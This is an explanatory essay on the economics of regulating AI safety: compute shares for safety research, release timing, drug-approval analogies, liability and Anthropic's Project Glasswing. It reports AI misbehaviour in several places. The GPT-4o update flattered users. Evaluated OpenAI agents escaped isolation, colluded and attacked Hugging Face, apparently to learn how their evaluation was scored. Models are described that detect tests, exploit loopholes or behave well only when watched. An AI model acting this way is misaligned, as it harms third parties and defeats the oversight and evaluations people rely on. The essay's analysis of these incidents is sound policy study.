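A regulator could limit the danger directly and let the company decide how many chips that takes. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling on the risk each company may run, such as 1 percent a month. But because of rivals, the regulator may also want to promise that development will not fall more than a year behind. In the companion paper on risk ceilings and deadlines, Gan asks when a regulator can promise both without knowing how productive safety research is.

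Without any safety research, the last model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard. Reducing the hazard to the permitted level means halving it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes just under three months if the company uses all its chips for safety research, for a total of 17.2 months. The full-speed schedule plus a year's delay gives the company 30 months. Since 17.2 months is about 57 percent of that time, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. Even at 57 percent, safety research would use every chip for the full 30 months, leaving none to build the models.

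Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least about a fifth above that minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development schedule from the beginning. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips for that schedule, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research.

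At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service, including everything they would have received in the first two years. The 11.5 percent budget comes to less than 0.4 percent of the value of five years' service. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough and customers would lose 4.1 percent. They lose about 9 percentage points more because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research.

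A real company probably couldn't go two years without customers. Gan's company keeps adding chips while it sells nothing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Without revenue, someone else would have to pay bills like that, perhaps governments or very patient investors.

A regulator who cannot set a minimum level of productivity has to choose between putting a ceiling on danger and fixing the shares of computing power. Under a ceiling, the company slows down for as long as safety research takes, so the dates are uncertain. Fixed shares make the dates predictable but leave the danger uncertain. They are also easier to enforce, because an auditor can count chips, while a ceiling would require outside assessors to measure the danger.

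A regulator loses little by choosing the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan tested ten versions of how it might work, varying its productivity and how well it transfers to stronger models. With the 11.5 percent budget, the best constant shares chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the result from the best constant shares chosen with full knowledge. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable, where the gap reaches 5.9 points. Such research speeds up development, so customers lose less than expected, and the regulator could have required more of it within the same budget.

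### What companies spend now

Anthropic has published more than most companies about the resources it gives to safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well staff oversee AI agents. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

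The figure covers one week, and the company sorted the work using best-effort labels. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the share understates the effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month reading a model's outputs uses little computing power. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for publishing the figure anyway, which is that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

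Gan calculates the customer share from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. By this calculation, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent in that half-year therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If the figure was exactly 73 percent and all of it went to research, the 6 percent for safety would be about 4 percent of the total. This is close to the 5 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario and less than a third of 14.77 percent.

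Other estimates put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. The larger research's share, the less delay each percentage point cut from it causes. In Gan's model, when that share is above 64 percent, it is better to take chips from research, whatever customers could do with them later. Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by trimming research, and that its customers are already short of computing power.

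The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. If free users and internal work unrelated to research account for more than about 9 of the 73 points, the research share could be below 64 percent. The accounts also measure dollars instead of chips. Gan's regulator controls one company, but a real company that cuts research will fall behind rivals that do not.

Anthropic seems to guard its chips for capability research closely. In the filing, it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If Anthropic had to find chips for safety work on its own, it would probably take them from customers before taking them from capability research.

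In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic reports that it has delayed releases and limited the first availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. The filing also describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz thinks the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" so that it sounds like a normal business. Because the filing was written to sell shares, it is not the best guide to what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

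To enforce a minimum safety share, an auditor has to tell safety research from capability research, which is harder than telling research from customer service. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals, and the company would describe some randomly chosen projects outside the capability category. Anything that improves capability at all would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so that a company couldn't meet its safety quota by relabelling work it wanted to do anyway.

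Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even when companies try to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. Such an audit could confirm a large cut in capability research, but it might miss the difference between a 5 percent safety share and a 10 percent one.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

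OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. A new team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to do the work.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20 percent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI continued safety research elsewhere in the company, so the team's end doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on safety in total.

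The 20 percent OpenAI promised was a share of the computing power it had in July 2023. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the original amount is 1.25 percent of the new total. A pledge to spend a share of future computing power would have grown with the company. In 2024 a group of prominent AI researchers asked for something closer to that, at least a third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is far below a third, though that figure counts only chips, not salaries.

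### What customers will pay for

AI providers will do some safety work without a pledge, because buyers want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation.

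The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can do further safety training with its own data before they all compete for customers. The cost of producing one unit, say one booking, is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive accidents are, and β is how easily the model learns. If β is one half, a business needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs. The first improvements are therefore the cheapest, and a provider has good reason to make them early.

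In the main model, the provider pays nothing when the chatbot goes wrong, but it still gains from a safer chatbot because a business with fewer accidents will accept a higher fee. Suppose a safety improvement costs the provider $6 million and saves the businesses $10 million. If the two sides split the savings equally, the provider gets $5 million and loses $1 million overall, even though together they would gain $4 million. The provider has already spent the $6 million when the bargaining starts, so it can't insist on getting it back. Tsoy finds that providers may spend too little on safety for this kind of reason.

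Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, and it ignores what they lose. In Gan's model, competition between AI companies makes them neglect safety, but here it makes their customers, the agencies, buy more of it. The results differ because an agency's own accidents cost it money straight away.

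A legal minimum for safety raises spending in Tsoy's model. A strict minimum also lowers profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. It leaves out catastrophic risks, but its logic suggests that hardly any buyers would pay to reduce them. A travel agency gains nothing when its chatbot refuses to help design a virus, because the victims would be strangers. Losing control of AI would harm the agency too. But paying extra for a careful supplier would protect it very little, because another supplier could still cause the disaster, so each buyer does better by letting others pay.

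Someone other than the buyer must then cover the cost. Companies sometimes add protections that no buyer will pay for, as several did with safeguards against biological weapons in their 2025 models. Fear of lawsuits or future regulation, or the convictions of the people in charge, may have been enough to motivate them. But these motives compete with the wish to stay ahead, while work on reliability helps a company stay ahead.

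The strongest objection to this sharp division is that some alignment work has improved both products and safety. One example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Tsoy counts this as a safety investment. OpenAI used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and the new models also made up facts less often. Alignment researchers had been working on how to make a model follow instructions, which customers also wanted.

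This may happen more as companies sell AI that works on its own. A business has good reason to pay for an agent that doesn't delete the company's files or ignore its instructions, and some methods that prevent such failures could also help control much stronger systems. So the market may fund more alignment work than the example of the virus suggests.

Human feedback mostly corrects problems people can see, such as rude answers and obvious mistakes. A model that behaves well only while people are watching would get good ratings. Customers would have no complaint until it misbehaved, so methods for detecting such a model are difficult to sell, even though they would be valuable to everyone.

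Training on human feedback also made chatbots far more useful, which brought in customers and money for the race. Under Dean and Larsen's rules, it would therefore count as capability research. That classification makes sense for an auditor who wants to slow the race, but it would give companies a reason to move chips away from work that improves both safety and the product.

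## Testing before release or learning from use

Customers can't ask for a repair until somebody has noticed the fault, and some faults are too rare for testers to find. Suppose a medicine badly harms one patient in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including no such case (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). If a million people then take the medicine, it will harm about 100 of them, and doctors may begin to see a pattern.

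Drug companies must test new medicines before selling them, but AJMC reported that nearly a quarter of 560 drugs US regulators approved between 2001 and 2019 later needed a safety action, such as a withdrawal or a stronger warning. Later patients benefit from what happened to earlier ones. Economists disagree about whether companies should therefore release a new technology early, so that people find its faults sooner.

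### Two models with opposite advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting such technologies slowly. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. A disaster would damage every industry using the new technology, and some of them couldn't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely.

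In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent, and a disastrous technology takes 20 years on average to show it. After t quiet years, the chance has fallen to

μ(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

or about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The damage would be between one and five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it. Those with the least to lose should switch first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the last industry should switch after about 40 years. By their formula, no industry should switch during the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

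A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows with its abilities and losing a few years of use at the start matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the technology improves at 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This argument holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces in the affected industry. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

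Without regulation, companies switch to AI too early because they count only the damage they would suffer. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They suggest barring the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Gans, a Toronto economist, is a different person from Gan, who built the race models. His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit b, but with probability μ it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more people use it in the first period, the likelier they are to discover the damage, and if everyone uses it they are certain to. If they can then stop, the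 expected value of adopting AI fully at the start is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period, when people continue only if AI has turned out to be harmless.

Take a benefit of 1, damage of 4, a 30 percent chance of harm and a weight of 0.95. The first period loses 0.2 on average, but the second adds 0.665, so society should adopt AI immediately. If use taught nothing, adoption would make sense only when the chance of harm was below 25 percent. Learning raises that limit to about 39 percent. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in its formula for the limit where this calculation gives a plus. Its version would put the limit at 64 percent.)

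Gans's advice changes if people can't stop using AI, because early users then keep suffering the damage. A government that would otherwise have adopted AI fully should start more cautiously, while one that would have refused it may do better to adopt a little.

### Does time teach, or use?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do, so they learn as much by waiting as by using it. Gans assumes that people learn only from use. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement. When Gans adds learning over time, which he calls "lab learning", to his own model, learning is no longer a reason to hurry.

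Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for misuses such as help with cyberattacks, which specialists can test for. Gans argues that laboratory testing works well when a product behaves the same way after release, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. Laboratory tests can't show a school whether its students will stop making an effort once AI can write their essays.

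Testing AI is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This strengthens Gans's case for learning about ordinary faults through use, but not about catastrophes, because that knowledge is worthless if there is no second period in which to use it.

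### An example with 10,000 users

Suppose an AI system that advises people about their debts is worth $100 to each user. There is a 30 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cost each user $400. The company could offer it to all 10,000 customers at once, or to 1,000 of them for a year and then to the other 9,000. If there is a fault, the first 1,000 will discover it, and the company will withdraw the system. The company could also spend a year testing the system first, which would find the fault half the time. These are the average results:

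| | Each of the 1,000 early users | Each of the 9,000 later users | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to all at once | −$20 | −$20 | −$200,000 |
| Release to 1,000 first | −$20 | +$70 | +$610,000 |
| Test for a year, then release to all | +$25 | +$25 | +$250,000 |
| Test for a year, then release to 1,000 first | +$25 | +$70 | +$655,000 |

If the fault exists and the company skips the testing, the early users lose $300 each, or $300,000 in total. Their discovery of the fault saves the later users $2.7 million. People who understood these odds would refuse to go first, but the company could make it a fair bet by paying them $20 each. That would cost $20,000, a small fraction of what the later users gain.

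The year of testing helps only the early users. Later users get the same $70 with or without it, but they wait a year longer if the system is tested first. Testing before the staged release is worthwhile for the whole group if a year's delay reduces the system's value by less than about 7 percent.

A small first release protects people only if the harm stays among its users. Suppose instead that the fault lets criminals into the records of all 10,000 people as soon as anyone uses the system, and that this costs each person $400. Releasing the system to 1,000 people first would then lose $470,000 on average. With a year of testing beforehand, the same staged release would gain $115,000. So the case for learning from use is weakest for dangers that spread to third parties, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

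### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about most technologies by using them, and learn more as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how willing it is to take risks.

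Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go faster. The company can go more slowly, and it pays no tax. In the debt example without prior testing, the cap would be 1,000 users in the first year and, if no fault had appeared, 10,000 in the second.

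They prove that no other rule, including a tax, guarantees a better result in the worst case. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, it does no worse for society than the regulator would have done. The company likes risk more than society does, so if it stays below the cap, it probably has bad news, and society gains from its caution. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Otherwise, a regulator might give in once a company had expanded.

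The model has only one company, so there is no race. It also requires a regulator that can estimate benefits and harms well enough to know what it would do in the company's place. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit for AI should be. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simpler approach in which a regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxing harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

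### Faster approval of medicines

All these results come from models, but medicines provide measured evidence, because the United States sped up drug approvals in the 1990s and researchers could study the effects. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months. They credit the Act with about two thirds of the decline between 1991 and 2002.

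Faster access to drugs benefited both patients and companies. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. Consumers received half of the total at the low end and about two thirds at the high end. The researchers also estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 years. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the Act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

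But the bound was probably much too low. It relied on reports to the FDA, which are voluntary for patients and doctors, and most adverse reactions are never reported. For Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the estimate based on these reports was 1,349 deaths. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), writing in *The Lancet*, instead compared members of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took other painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of those were fatal, even the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, that is more than 600,000 years of life, twice the highest estimate of what faster approval saved.

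An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Still, the harm from one widely used drug could outweigh the benefit of many good decisions, and an average over years without such a drug would understate the risk.

Vioxx also shows that widespread use can fail to reveal a drug's harm. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Millions of people had taken Vioxx by the time a long trial comparing it with a placebo established the risk and Merck withdrew it.

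### Decisions made just before a deadline

Deadlines might also do harm by making reviewers rush. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found severe safety problems with 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in either group could change the result substantially.

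*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, covers 337 drugs and shows clearly that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. For priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, the monthly chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the Act. Drugs approved near the deadline also had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest kind, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short the final work on labels and risk management. They accept that the deadlines may still do more good than harm.

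In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending itself, though it also knows its own records well.

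Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the Act don't settle the matter either. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in how often the drugs received black-box warnings. PNHP, an American doctors' group, reported research that also counted withdrawals and found that the combined rate rose from 21.2 to 26.7 percent. There is strong evidence that faster approval got drugs to patients sooner, but not that deadlines made the drugs more dangerous.

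Speed also affects which country gets a drug first. Before the Act, many drugs went on sale in Europe before they reached the United States, so American doctors could learn from European patients. The economist Mary Olson found in *Eliminating the U.S. Drug Lag* (2013) that Americans had more serious adverse reactions when a drug had been used less abroad. Americans got the drugs sooner and took over some of the risk that Europeans used to bear. Olson's evidence also has a weakness, because the drugs that companies choose to launch first in America may differ from other drugs.

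AI differs from medicines in ways that mostly make early release riskier. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, and they can usually stop. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a company may change a chatbot every few weeks, making earlier evidence outdated. An independent agency decides when a drug is ready, while AI companies still make most release decisions themselves, even where laws require some testing. However, a company can often replace a faulty model for everyone within a day, which favours early release.

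### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd plans and encouraging bad decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the process took about a day.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had tested the update before release. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers,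 probably contributed to the flattery.

The public found the fault within days and OpenAI could reverse the release, which seems to support Gans. But OpenAI could have learned the same thing before release from an inexpensive test for flattery, which it promised to add afterwards. The small trial was also learning from use, and it misled OpenAI because people often like flattery. As with Vioxx, asking the right question about users was more informative than having many of them.

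ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time. Most were probably unharmed, but OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and nobody has measured how a few days of flattery affected users in a crisis. The benefits went to later users, including users of other chatbots whose developers could read OpenAI's account. None of the early users had agreed to take part in an experiment. OpenAI has since proposed letting some users volunteer to test new versions, which would be fairer because they would at least know they were going first.

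### When the test itself does the harm

In Gans's model, the only downside of laboratory learning is the time it takes. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of its AI agents and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack hit a third party before OpenAI had released the agents to the public.

METR investigated an incident in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

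A month earlier, Koh and Sanguanmoo had written that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that the 2023 call for a pause therefore looked premature. The break-in shows that a limit on public releases would miss some of the danger, although one incident doesn't refute their view. An adaptive speed limit would have to cover testing too, perhaps by requiring stronger isolation as agents become more capable.

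The incident also divided benefits and harms unusually sharply. OpenAI learned that its isolation was inadequate, and other developers could learn this from METR's findings, while Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the evaluation and, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, could not have weighed the risk beforehand.

### Who pays afterwards

After an accident, courts can make a company compensate the people it harmed. The prospect of paying should also make companies more careful in advance. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would adopt the new technology at the right speed.

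However, a company can't pay more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It wouldn't spend $3 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, although the public would be $7 billion better off on balance. If the accident were a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no courts to award damages.

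Liability can fall short even when the company survives. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits. Divided among the families of the 38,700 people in the lower estimate of deaths, that would have been about $125,000 per family, years after the death. Many victims of a common illness can't prove what caused it, and someone who made a terrible decision after a chatbot encouraged it would have the same problem.

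One proposed remedy is to charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add punitive damages when an accident reveals the risk of a larger disaster that would be impossible to compensate. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. The Hugging Face break-in might be such a case, but a court would have to estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe that never occurred, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

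California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Foreseeability matters because negligence law generally covers only harm that a careful company would have anticipated. The case is at an early stage. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to secure their tests as well as their products. The incident itself will also make it harder for developers to argue that the next such incident was unforeseeable.

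Stronger liability also has downsides for later users. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. Some of the implants that companies didn't develop might have helped patients.

Lawsuits may also make companies less willing to say what went wrong. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, it helped its competitors avoid the same mistake, but it also gave potential plaintiffs a list of the warnings it had overlooked. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA, usually without facing a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar system for AI could protect the reports while still letting victims sue over the accident.

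## Who gets early access

A developer can also give selected groups access to a system before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for spam and fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and in between let some research groups study the larger ones. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The researchers could fix little in those nine months, because a software update can't stop people from believing fake news.

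Early access can do more when the danger comes from faults that somebody can fix. Most large programs contain security flaws, mistakes in the code that let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. An AI model that finds these flaws is useful both to attackers and to the maintainers who look after the code. If the maintainers get the model first, they can find a flaw, write a patch that corrects it and send the patch to users. Attackers who later get an equally good model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the patch, whether or not that person has heard of the model.

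How much protection this gives depends on how long the defenders have, how fast they repair and who they are.

### How long the defenders have

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model from any source, so the developer only partly controls how long it lasts. One likely source is a downloadable model. Anyone with enough computing power can run one and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back. Estimates from 2026 put the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones, which companies run on their own machines. Defenders should therefore plan on having about four months at most.

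That figure is rough because it describes general ability, and downloadable models may lag by more or less in hacking. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would match its best hacking model within 6 to 12 months. But a theft or a careless release by one rival could end the interval much sooner.

Defenders can't spend all of the interval writing patches, because users need time to install them. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is earlier. If users need those 45 days, a four-month interval leaves about 77 days for finding, checking and patching.

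### Who got Mythos, and on what terms

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead it started *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which selected organisations use the model to secure important software. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

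The partners were to use the model for defence. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). Much of the internet runs on such code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

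At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Some had asked for this, fearing publicity would attract attackers. Lawmakers and others objected that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, and in May Anthropic began letting partners share findings, tools and code with anyone, as long as they left time for patching (Quartz, 2026).

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber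 Defense* (2026), Anthropic opened more of the model's security abilities to defenders and set up a $35 million fund to give open-source developers free use. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

Everyone else had to wait, including people who wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary work such as programming, where it had the best scores of any model on a range of tasks. But the wait was short. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. By 12 June, its customers were using Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

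### What they found and what they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to the company's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

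Outsiders can't check most of what partners do with their own software, so the best evidence comes from the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
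| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them are probably mistaken.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, drew a harsher conclusion from the same programme. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that he counted only 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. The 217 are about 0.6 percent of the possible flaws, but nobody has checked most of those, so it makes more sense to compare fixes with reports. Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws by Garrity's count and 12 percent by Anthropic's.

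The two counts differ because Garrity relied on the status given in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's higher figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. This difference also weakens Garrity's finding, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that the ledger showed only 15 new fixes between September and November. He had noted in September that Anthropic's total stood at 421, so by the broader count maintainers patched about 208 flaws in that time.

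Garrity also seems to have misread a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own. Garrity has better evidence for the same worry in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), where he counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. If other defenders can find a flaw before Anthropic reports it, attackers may be able to as well.

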